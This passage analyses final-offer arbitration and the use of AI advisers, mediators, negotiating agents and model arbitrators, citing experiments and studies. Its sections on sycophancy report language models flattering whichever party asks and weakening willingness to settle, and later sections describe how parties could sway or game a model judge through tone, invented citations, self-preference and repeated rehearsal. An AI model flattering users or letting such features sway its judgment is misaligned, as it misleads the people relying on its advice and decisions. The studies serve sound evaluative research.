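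| | Amended rule | Ordinary final offers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted claim | $50 | $100 |
| Average claim | $51–52 | $56 |
| Pairs that settled when they could bargain | 93% | 75% |

Claims under the amended rule clustered around $50, as predicted. Under ordinary final offers, they ranged across the whole scale and averaged far less than the predicted $100. The two averages did not differ reliably, so the main benefit of the amended rule was to make the other side's behaviour more predictable. Deck and colleagues think this gave the players an obvious figure to settle on.

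An equal split was an obvious choice in this game, which may have made the amended rule look better than it is. In the 2007 experiment, Deck and colleagues made one player's payoff uncertain and also tested conventional arbitration. The amended rule again did better than ordinary final-offer arbitration, but they found it only weakly better than conventional arbitration.

The amended rule also performs badly when the parties don't behave as the theory predicts. In an example from the students' instructions, one player asks for $75 of the $100, the other offers $35, and the arbitrator favours $95. The first player receives $155 and the second loses $55. Real parties would probably resist a procedure that can award the winner twice what it asked for.

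## AI advisers and mediators before a decision is made

Most disputes settle before an arbitrator rules, so an AI tool can change the outcome without drafting an award. One party may use a tool to predict the award, both parties may use one as a mediator, or each may use its own to negotiate.

An adviser prone to *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering the person who asks) can make both sides less willing to settle by telling each that it is right. A mediator that tends toward the midpoint between the two positions can help them settle, but perhaps on poor terms.

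### How two forecasts can block a settlement

Suppose a builder demands $240,000 for extra work and the owner offers nothing. On the facts, the arbitrator would award about $100,000, and a hearing would cost each side $15,000. If both sides know this and care only about the average result, the builder should accept anything above $85,000 and the owner should pay anything up to $115,000. The contract zone is $30,000 wide, the sum of the two sides' hearing costs.

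The next table shows how biased forecasts change the zone.

| Advice | Builder's forecast | Owner's forecast | Builder accepts at least | Owner pays up to | Contract zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | $100,000 | $100,000 | $85,000 | $115,000 | $30,000 |
| Each adviser leans $10,000 toward its user | $110,000 | $90,000 | $95,000 | $105,000 | $10,000 |
| Each adviser leans $20,000 toward its user | $120,000 | $80,000 | $105,000 | $95,000 | None |
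| A neutral gives both sides the midpoint of their positions | $120,000 | $120,000 | $105,000 | $135,000 | $30,000 |

In the third row, the parties spend $30,000 between them on a hearing, even though each adviser's forecast was off by only 20%. In the last row, the parties have as much room to settle as they would with accurate forecasts, because both forecasts contain the same error. But if they settle at $120,000, the owner pays $5,000 more than the award and the hearing would have cost him on average.

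When arbitration is cheaper, it takes less optimism to eliminate the settlement zone. If the savings that the American Arbitration Association advertises cut each side's cost by 40%, to $9,000, the zone would be $18,000 wide under accurate forecasts, and the mild bias in the second row would eliminate it.

### Optimism under final offers

Dickinson (2006), in *The Chilling Effect of Optimism*, showed that optimism also moves the parties' equilibrium offers further apart under the final-offer rule. In his laboratory experiments, optimism led to wider gaps between final positions and more disputes. He concluded that the final-offer rule can combine with optimism to make the chilling effect worse.

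The standard model of final offers shows how this could happen. In the earlier wage example, both sides expected the arbitrator to favour 5%, with a standard deviation of one point, and their equilibrium offers were 3.75% and 6.25%. Now suppose the union's adviser predicts 5.5% and management's predicts 4.5%, and each side assumes the other has the same forecast. The union asks for 6.75% and management offers 3.25%, so the gap grows from 2.5 points to 3.5.

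Once the two sides see each other's offers, each puts its own chance of winning at 69%, close to the 68% that negotiators estimated in the experiment Bazerman and Farber cite. The union expects an average award of 5.67%, and management expects 4.33%. Their forecasts of the arbitrator's view differ by one point, but their forecasts of the award differ by 1.34 points, so only the cost of a hearing could still persuade them to settle. With a conventional arbitrator who ignored the offers, their forecasts of the award would have differed by only one point.

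Dickinson suggests that correcting the parties' expectations could improve bargaining. Giving both sides the same forecast might correct those expectations, but like any neutral recommendation, it could also give cautious parties less reason to settle.

### The same quarrel from each side

No study appears to have measured how much an AI's forecast of an award favors the party who asks for it. The closest evidence comes from personal quarrels.

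In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,591 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had sided with the poster in every story. GPT-4o rewrote each story as the other party might tell it, and 11 models judged the two versions separately. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the disputes. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

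This doesn't prove that the models were flattering their users, because a model that cleared 70% of narrators at random would clear both in 49% of the quarrels. When the researchers rewrote the stories in the third person, so that nobody seemed to be asking about their own conduct, GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's hardly changed. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the models being given only one side's account, whoever is asking.

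The same problem could affect a party preparing for arbitration. A forecast from the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator, for example, depends on what the party using it puts in the file. If the party leaves out its opponent's best documents, the forecast will probably be too optimistic even if the model isn't sycophantic. Adding the documents might correct this, but telling the model to be blunt would not.

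Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. If the lost detail is the one that put the narrator in the wrong, a model that clears the narrator has judged the rewritten story correctly. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Wang also found a rate of 49% in DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before answering, compared with 66% in DeepSeek V3.

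Newer models still clear both sides, but how often depends on how people access them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,000 pairs of stories, using both the consumer websites and the programming interfaces that software companies use. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface and 43.0% on its website, while ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on the website. The study could not identify the cause. A party who types a dispute into a chatbot may therefore get more or less flattering advice than a law firm whose software uses the same model.

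The way a person describes a conflict can also change a model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 stories from the same forum without changing the underlying conflicts. Trivial edits changed the verdict 7.5% of the time, about as often as it changed when the models were given the same story twice. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrasing, changed it 24.3% of the time.

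The format of the question had an even larger effect. When the researchers varied only where the instructions appeared or whether the explanation came before the verdict, the verdicts matched 67.6% of the time. Adding a sentence in which narrators defended themselves often led the models to blame them more, so models evidently do not just repeat the user's opinion. A party who wants a reliable forecast should ask for it in several ways, including from the opponent's point of view.

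### What flattering advice does to people

Advice of this kind can make people less willing to make peace. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where most readers thought they were in the wrong, then read AI advice that either backed them or did not. In the second, participants talked with a model for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

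People who got the sycophantic advice rated themselves more in the right than those who got the more critical advice, by 62% in the imagined quarrel and 25% in the real one. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, such as by apologising or changing their behaviour, by 28% in the imagined quarrel and 10% in the real one. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and that person's perspective less often, which may partly explain these differences.

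Everyone in these experiments received advice, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from the flattering model hardening people and how much from the critical one softening them. The experiments also dealt with apologies between people who know each other. The effect on settlements for money could be smaller, because a builder can feel entirely in the right and still accept $90,000 if he expects a poor award.

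Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A party choosing between two advisers may therefore prefer the sycophantic one, which makes settlement harder. An arbitrator's award could show that the adviser's forecast was bad, but a party who settles never learns what the arbitrator would have decided.

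An adviser can be honest without being harsh. Many tests of sycophancy count sympathetic or indirect wording as a sign of it, and *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can penalise ordinary tact. The researchers took human comments telling people they were in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to acknowledge the other person's view. The rewritten comments kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as much more sycophantic.

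In another experiment, 200 participants compared such rewrites with the originals. They rated the rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person in the wrong would be more likely to listen to the rewrites. For comments written by models, the difference in ratings was only 0.13 points. This criticism applies to scores for tone, not to the test of whether a model clears both sides.

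When Isley and colleagues had each model form its own judgment first, they could make the models more receptive without making them more deferential. An adviser in a dispute could likewise decide on its forecast before writing a sympathetic explanation.

Developers may not be able to remove sycophancy just by changing how people rate answers. *ELEPHANT* found that the answers people prefer in training data are more validating and less direct than the ones they reject, which suggests that preference training is a cause. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. The models' scores on three sycophancy tests were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons,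 by 4.2 points on average.

In supervised fine-tuning, the preceding training stage, a model learns to imitate example answers, so a company that trained an adviser on lawyers' letters would have to check whether the lawyers flattered their clients.

### Why a midpoint on every issue wastes value

A mediator that treats both sides evenly can still give them a bad deal. Suppose a builder and a homeowner disagree about how much of a disputed $20,000 the homeowner should pay, and how much of a ten-week delay the builder should make up. Each week made up is worth $3,000 to the homeowner, who is paying rent elsewhere, and costs the builder $1,000 in overtime.

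| Settlement | Owner's net gain | Builder's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Owner pays $10,000, builder makes up five weeks | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Owner pays $20,000, builder makes up ten weeks | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The first settlement takes the midpoint on both issues. The second gives the builder everything he wants on money and the owner everything she wants on time, and each of them does twice as well as under the first.

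To find this trade, a mediator has to know that time matters more to the owner than to the builder. The owner has a reason to hide this, because the builder could charge her more if he knew how badly she wanted to move in. A mediator who doesn't know the parties' priorities might propose a trade in the wrong direction, and splitting every issue down the middle avoids that. It is therefore a reasonable response to ignorance, but a poor one when the mediator could have asked each side in private.

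### AI mediators and novice human mediators

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested whether AI mediators find such trades. In its 164 simulated disputes, a buyer believed an online seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey. The seller had refused a refund, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They could bargain over the refund, the two reviews and apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among the issues to show which mattered most, and the mediator could see both sides' priorities.

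GPT-5 wrote the messages in the AI-mediated disputes. The human mediators were people recruited online, without professional training.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Opportunities used to suggest a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| Novice human | 50 | 58% | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54% | – |

The differences in the rate of agreement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). It is clearer that the AI suggested trades much more often. In one message, it proposed either returning the jersey for a full refund or keeping it for a partial refund while both sides revised their reviews. One human mediator told the parties only that both would have to make some compromises.

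These suggestions may have helped. When the two sides had different priorities, AI-mediated pairs tended to get more combined value than human-mediated pairs, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.056). The sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI intervened, but did not detectably change after a human did. A language model scored the emotions in the messages, and its anger scores agreed only moderately with people's.

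The experiment gives some reason to doubt that AI mediators propose the midpoint on everything. But the AI mediators had an easier job than a real mediator, who would have to discover the parties' priorities and might be misled about them. GPT-4o also played every buyer, so the mediator had only one human to persuade in each dispute. Professional mediators would probably suggest trades more often than the novices did.

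### When models bargain for the parties

Parties can also let models negotiate for them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity of a product and the total payment, but only the buyer knew how well the product was likely to sell.

The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, before any charge for delay, secured 95.4% of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds on average, while the theory predicts 1.25. When the experiment charged for delay, they lost between 21% and 34% of the possible gains as a result. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

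Models that reached agreement did not always divide the gains equally. Buyers' average share across all the models was close to half, at 53.5%, but it varied by company. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. In negotiations between different companies' models, swapping the buyer and seller roles shifted the division by 7 to 18 percentage points.

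A more capable model did not always get a larger share of the gains. When Liang and Xu replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini, against the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%, but Qwen's best model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. The instructions mattered more than the choice of model. The level of patience set in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the design produced. A party could therefore gain a lot by telling its model to be patient.

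Models may agree so often partly because they concede so much. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old, play the same games. With three kinds of chip, the models achieved up to 62% of the possible gains, and people achieved 59%. The models made generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people's offers followed norms of fairness and were refused more often. A conventional program that bargained hard did best, achieving up to 80% even though many of its offers were rejected.

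A rate near 99% is unlikely to carry over to legal disputes. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, any profitable contract was better than no deal, whereas a party to a dispute can reject an offer and still hope for an award. A model's tendency to concede could also conflict with its sycophancy. It might assure a builder that his claim is worth $120,000 and then accept $90,000 on his behalf.

### Forecasts before a real hearing

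No published experiment appears to have let both parties use AI forecasts before a real arbitration. An arbitration service could run one by randomly assigning willing pairs of parties to three groups. The first group would get no forecast. In the second, each party would get a private forecast based on its own file. In the third, both parties would get the same forecast, based on both files. Before the talks began, every party would write down the award it expected.

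If one-sided files or sycophancy make parties too optimistic, their expectations should be furthest apart in the second group, and the fewest pairs should settle there. A high settlement rate in the third group would be harder to interpret, because a forecast that took the midpoint of the two positions would also bring the parties together. To check the settlement amounts, the service could pay arbitrators to decide a random sample of the settled cases on paper, without seeing the forecasts or the settlements. It could then compare their awards with the agreed amounts.

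## A language model as final-offer arbitrator

No published study appears to have had a language model choose between two parties' final offers. The models in the Kleros test picked winners, but the parties had not made offers with that choice in mind. The closest evidence comes from judge models that pick the better of two answers, and the rest is inference from the theory of final offers.

### One case from offers to award

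Suppose a builder and a restaurant owner disagree about payment for extra work, and agree to let a named model settle it by choosing one side's figure. They could borrow most of the procedure from human arbitration. Under Rule 33 of the *Comprehensive Arbitration Rules & Procedures* of JAMS, a large American arbitration provider, the parties exchange written proposals at least seven days before the hearing and may revise them until the hearing closes.

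The owner proposes $80,000 and the builder $150,000. After seeing the owner's figure, the builder cuts his own to $130,000.

The model first reads the evidence and arguments without seeing either offer. It does this in 50 separate runs, and the arbitration service records the average award, $100,000, as the model's estimate. The model then sees both offers and must choose one. The owner's offer of $80,000 is $20,000 from the estimate and the builder's demand of $130,000 is $30,000 from it, so a consistent model picks the owner's. The builder gets $80,000 but would have won with any demand between $100,000 and $120,000.

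An arbitrator who split the difference would have awarded $105,000. The final-offer rule rules out that award, but the model's choice may depend on more than which offer is closer to its estimate.

### What sways a model that compares two texts

Two studies from October and November 2026 measured how irrelevant features of a text affect judge models. In the October study, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff gave 15 judges pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They changed one thing, such as the order of the answers, and counted how many verdicts changed. They then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again.

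Five of the judges were text-writing models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Eight were *typed decision models* like Jev, which give probabilities instead of text. The table gives the range for each group.

| What the researchers changed | Verdicts changed per 100, text-writing models | Typed decision models |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped the order of the answers | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Padded the better answer with redundant sentences | 10–19 | 2–14 |
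| Padded the worse answer | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| Rewrote one answer in an emotional tone | 29–38 | 24–39 |
| Added an invented citation to the better answer | 26–35 | 8–38 |
| Added an invented citation to the worse answer | 9–32 | 8–18 |
| Claimed that most people prefer the worse answer | 1–6 | 3–27 |

The order in which answers appear, the best-known source of bias in judge models, now has almost no effect on the newest text-writing models. Tone has a much larger effect. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the text-writing models chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often, so a builder with a strong case could lose by filing an angry brief. Citations also counted against the answer that contained them.

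That inference needs some caution, because the emotional answers were solutions to maths and science questions, where anger is out of place, and rewriting them may also have made them less clear. Some of the invented citations were implausible, so a judge may have been right to mark down the answers that used them. Nobody knows whether the same models would mark down a brief for citing real precedents.

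The November study, *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern for length. It compared the verdicts of twelve somewhat older judges, up to GPT-5, with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, and people chose it 60.2% of the time. For verdicts on overall quality, this gap was about nine points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and close to zero when the lengths were similar.

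The two results are compatible. Lukassen and colleagues added sentences that contained no new information, while the longer answers in the other study may have contained more. The studies also used models of different generations. A party therefore can't assume that a longer brief will help or hurt.

Mikhailov and colleagues also found a larger position bias. When the same two answers were shown in both orders, the models picked whichever came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Weaker models accounted for most of this bias, and GPT-5 leaned slightly toward the second answer.

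They also tested whether judges favour text from their own family of models. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge chose that model's answers 5 to 11 points more often than human preferences and other judges' choices would predict. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. Among the exceptions, Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own answers.

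Models wrote every answer in that comparison, so it cannot show whether a model acting as judge would prefer a machine-written brief to a lawyer's. Lukassen and colleagues found that falsely crediting the worse answer to a famous model changed at most 6% of verdicts by the 2026 text-writing models. If such judges do favour machine-written briefs, the cause is more likely to be the writing itself than being told who wrote them. A party might gain an advantage by drafting its brief with the model that will decide the case, at least if its opponent does not do the same.

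### When the verdict depends on the order

The obvious remedy for position bias is to run the case twice, once with each offer first. If the same offer wins both times, it becomes the award; otherwise, the service needs a rule for what to do next.

In the October study, swapping the answers changed between 4% and 15% of the 2026 text-writing models' verdicts, a range that includes random changes. Swapping could change more verdicts in final-offer arbitration, which tends to produce close calls because the parties place their offers on either side of the award they expect. In most of the tests, the typed decision models were less consistent on close calls. They changed about 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 60%, compared with 3% of those above 90%.

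Suppose the builder and owner's model flips its choice whenever the midpoint of the offers is within $10,000 of its $100,000 estimate, and the owner's offer stays at $80,000. The service could treat a flip as a tie and award the midpoint, or award whichever offer is closer to the recorded estimate.

| Builder asks for | Midpoint of the offers | Award if a flip means the midpoint | Award if the estimate breaks the tie |
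|---|---|---|---|
| $115,000 | $97,500 | $97,500 | $115,000 |
| $130,000 | $105,000 | $105,000 | $80,000 |
| $138,000 | $109,000 | $109,000 | $80,000 |
| $150,000 | $115,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

The midpoint rule brings compromise back. Within the range where the verdict flips, each extra dollar the builder demands earns him 50 cents, just as it would with an arbitrator who splits the difference. He therefore does best by asking for almost $140,000. The owner can respond by cutting her offer to $62,000, which returns the midpoint to $100,000 but also gives the builder room to raise his demand again. If the range stays equally wide, the two can keep moving further apart indefinitely.

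A coin toss gives the same average award as the midpoint, so it is just as tempting to a party that can bear the risk. Running the model a third time in a random order is little better than tossing a coin. Using the recorded estimate removes the temptation, because the builder then does best by asking for just under $120,000.

Another solution is to use a typed decision model and average its probabilities over the two orders of the offers. This removes position bias by construction but doubles the computation. Lukassen and colleagues found that it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. They did not test it on text-writing models, but a service could approximate the probabilities for one by running each order 20 times and counting the verdicts.

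Some people would welcome an award midway between the offers. Hasday (2018), in *Running it Twice (or Thrice)*, proposes that two arbitrators choose separately between the offers and that the parties get the midpoint if they disagree. In his example, the pitcher Dellin Betances asked for $5 million and the New York Yankees offered $3 million. Suppose three of five possible arbitrators would choose the club's figure and two the player's, so that the average award would be $3.8 million. A single arbitrator's award would differ from that figure by an average of $960,000, compared with $480,000 under Hasday's procedure.

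Hasday measures accuracy by what the average arbitrator would award, which may differ from what the facts support. But his procedure is less open to exaggeration than awarding the midpoint when a model flips. A given pair of offers leads to the same average award with two independent arbitrators as with one, so a party that cares only about the average has no new reason to ask for more. Parties who don't know which arbitrators they will get also can't easily aim for a split, whereas anyone who can run the model beforehand can find out exactly where it flips.

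### Rehearsing against the arbitrator

Parties already try to predict how arbitrators will decide their cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Zelis rolls out AI solution to help payers navigate No Surprises Act* describes a product that, according to its maker, shows health insurers how particular arbitrators and providers behave, to help the insurers plan their settlements. If the arbitrator were a publicly available model, a party could run the model itself to predict the decision.

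Models seem repeatable enough for this to be useful. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined 259 disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket, where holders of a digital token vote on how to resolve disputes. The best three models, using web search, matched 88–90% of the results. Two of them, Qwen Max and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave very stable answers over three runs in more than 95% of cases. But these disputes concerned public facts, and the sum awarded for contested building work would probably be harder to reproduce.

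In the standard model of final offers, the gap between the parties' offers is about 2.5 times the standard deviation of their uncertainty about the arbitrator. If the builder and owner expect an award of $100,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, they offer about $125,000 and $75,000. If rehearsals reduce the standard deviation to $4,000, they offer about $105,000 and $95,000. With only about $10,000 between them, they would probably settle near $100,000 to avoid the fees.

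Now suppose the facts support only $85,000, and the model overvalues this kind of claim. The parties still settle near $100,000, about $15,000 too high, because neither can expect a better award from the model. Human arbitrators also make mistakes, but those in a mixed group make different ones. Watts and Hoadley found very large differences between arbitrators in medical billing. A single model could repeat its error in thousands of cases, most of which would settle without anyone checking the model's valuation.

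This prediction is theoretical, and several things would weaken it. Parties who rehearse with one-sided files could both become too optimistic, as with AI advisers, and their offers could stay apart. A service could also keep its exact instructions secret, or a human reviewer could make the outcome less certain.

The model may also lack a stable preferred award. When Lukassen and colleagues moved the same text into a different layout, the typed decision models changed between 0.8% and 10.4% of their verdicts. A party that rehearses with a different layout from the one used in the arbitration could be misled.

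Because of that sensitivity, a party could also use rehearsals to test hundreds of versions of its brief and file the one that wins most often. With the short texts in the October study, 1,000 judgments by a 2026 text-writing model cost between $0.31 and $7.28. A full case file would cost much more, but probably still less than a lawyer's time. Parties might then put their effort into wording instead of making the more reasonable offers that the final-offer rule is meant to encourage.

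### Keeping offers and style out of the decision

The most useful safeguard is to have the model record an estimate before it sees the offers. This keeps the offers from pulling the estimate toward them, settles cases where the model's verdict flips, and gives the parties a figure they can check later.

JAMS already has a version of this for human arbitrators, often called "night baseball". If the parties agree to keep their proposals from the arbitrator, she makes an ordinary award, which is then replaced by the proposal closest to it. A model could likewise make an award without seeing the offers, and the closest offer could then be found by simple arithmetic. Because the model would not compare the two offers, there would be no position bias. New Jersey Courts' *Is “night baseball” arbitration permitted?* says that parties in the courts' pilot programme must instead use the classic format,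 in which the arbitrator knows the offers.

Hiding the offers is hard because the builder's invoices may add up to exactly what he demands, and a service cannot remove them without removing evidence. Central tendency bias or the tone of the briefs may also distort the estimate. Unlike Gibbons's arbitrator, a model that never sees the offers cannot learn from them.

To reduce the influence of style, a service could rewrite both sides' submissions in a neutral tone, with the same headings and a length limit. It could also check every citation and remove those that don't exist. Telling the model to ignore style is not enough. The judges in the October study had instructions to ignore order and length, but all eight typed decision models still showed a position bias, and padding the better answer changed verdicts.

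Rewriting can damage a case. More than half of the rewritten personal quarrels that Wang checked had lost important details. Each party should therefore approve the rewritten version of its own submission, although this takes time and gives the party a chance to put the persuasive language back.

### Panels and versions

Wolters Kluwer's article on the Kleros test compares its proposed panels of models to the courts of ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot heard a case. It suggests that large panels might remove the need to challenge individual models for bias.

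A panel of models can reduce the effect of one model's unusual leanings, such as a very strict view of the burden of proof, but it cannot correct errors that all the models share. The five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study agreed with human preferences 64% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about three-quarters of the time. The actual vote was right 68.2% of the time, slightly less than the best single judge at 68.8%. When one of the five judges was wrong about a comparison, a second was also wrong 69% of the time.

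Lukassen and colleagues similarly found that the prompts that changed the verdicts of typed decision models were nearly the same ones that affected text-writing models, with a correlation of 0.95. An angry brief that misleads one model would probably mislead most of a panel, so having a large panel is a poor reason to give up the right to challenge a model.

If the contract specifies which version of the model to use, a routine update can't change the outcome. In the Kleros test, two versions of Claude gave different outcomes. Disclosing the version lets the parties check its record and object to it, but also makes rehearsal easier. A fixed version also keeps its faults until the parties agree on a replacement. Wolters Kluwer's article points out that a company has a strong incentive to write a model that favours it into its contracts.

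### Consent to the model

Requiring both parties' consent helps with that problem only if both have a real choice. Broyde and Mei (2024) argue in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration* that the Federal Arbitration Act, the main American law on arbitration, allows parties to choose an AI arbitrator by contract. Consent does not make the model more accurate. A customer who accepts an app's terms has probably not compared models, while the company may have tested several on its past disputes.

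If the parties agree on a model after a dispute has begun, either can run the case through a proposed model first and refuse any model that rules against them. If they agree before a dispute, neither knows which side the model will favour in a particular case, but a company with thousands of customers can still know which side the model usually favours. It might be fairer to let the customer choose from a list of models that an independent body has tested.

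### Filing fees and human review

The cost of human arbitrators discourages many small claims. A model's decision may cost very little, so a service would have to set a filing fee deliberately. The fee's effect depends on who pays it and how well the parties can predict the result.

As in medical billing, a fee that only the loser pays does little to deter a claimant who expects to win, and she can learn what to expect by rehearsing her case with the model. If the fee is $600 and she stands to gain $400, a 95% chance of winning cuts her expected fee to $30, so she files. With only a 5% chance, she doesn't. Such a fee would deter claims that the model would reject, rightly or wrongly. A nonrefundable fee would also reduce the number of winning claims, but it would discourage some small, deserving ones.

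A fee cannot correct an arbitrator who accepts inflated offers. In medical billing arbitration, the median winning offer for surgery rose from about three times the benchmark in early 2023 to about 13 times in late 2024, according to the US Congressional Research Service.

Human review gives the parties a person to hold responsible and a chance to catch invented evidence, but it is less likely to catch a plausible misjudgment. The Quebec arbitrator's false citations exposed his use of AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on it without such obvious errors.

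A reviewer can't rely on the model's explanation either, because it can support the model's choice even when that choice is wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people only the reasons that judge models had given for verdicts that disagreed with human preferences. Readers could tell which verdict the model had reached from 87% of these explanations, and only 2% pointed to the verdict that people preferred. Under the JAMS rule, an arbitrator who picks between known proposals gives no written reasons.

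The final-offer rule also makes a reviewer's correction all or nothing. If the offers are $80,000 and $130,000 and the model picks the lower one, a reviewer who thinks the right figure is $104,000 leaves the award in place, while one who thinks it is $106,000 raises it by $50,000. Reviewers would give more information by writing down their own figure before seeing the model's. Doing that in every case would remove most of the savings, so a service might do it for a random sample and publish the differences between the two figures.

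### Choosing an offer or naming a sum

A service that has measured a model's offer weight has an alternative to the final-offer rule. It can let the model name a sum and then subtract the influence of the offers:

corrected award = (model's award − offer weight × midpoint) / (1 − offer weight)

Suppose the builder and owner's model has an offer weight of 0.2, and the owner again offers $80,000.

| Builder asks for | Model names a sum | Corrected sum | Model picks the closer offer |
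|---|---|---|---|
| $115,000 | $99,500 | $100,000 | $115,000 |
| $130,000 | $101,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| $180,000 | $106,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| $280,000 | $116,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |

Without the correction, the builder gains only $1,000 for each extra $10,000 he demands, but nothing in the procedure discourages him from demanding more. The final-offer rule does discourage him, but its awards here are $15,000 or $20,000 away from the model's own estimate. The correction removes the reward for exaggeration and recovers the model's estimate exactly, provided the offer weight really is 0.2.

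Human arbitrators in Bazerman and Farber's experiment gave less weight to offers that were far apart, and a model might do the same. A service would therefore have to measure the weight the model gives to offers for several sizes of gap and types of dispute, and repeat the measurements for every new version of the model. Withholding the offers from the model is simpler, because they can then influence the sum only if the evidence reveals them.

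When the dispute is over a single sum of money, a model that names a figure without seeing the offers therefore seems better than one that must choose between them. In the New Jersey simulations, too, well-informed arbitrators came closer to the ideal raise when they were free to set the award themselves. The difference shrinks if both parties can predict the model almost perfectly, because their final offers will then be close to its figure.

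The final-offer rule limits the damage from an absurd figure, which matters more when the arbitrator is a model than when it is a person. For example, one model predicted €1.5 million in a human rights case. Under the final-offer rule, it could only have chosen between the parties' figures.

JAMS also offers a milder protection. The parties agree on a minimum and a maximum, which the arbitrator does not learn without their consent, and an award outside these limits moves to the nearer one. If the builder and owner agreed on limits of $70,000 and $140,000, the model could still award $100,000, but an award of $1 million would become $140,000. If the parties are too far apart to agree on limits, the final-offer rule still works with whatever figures they submit.
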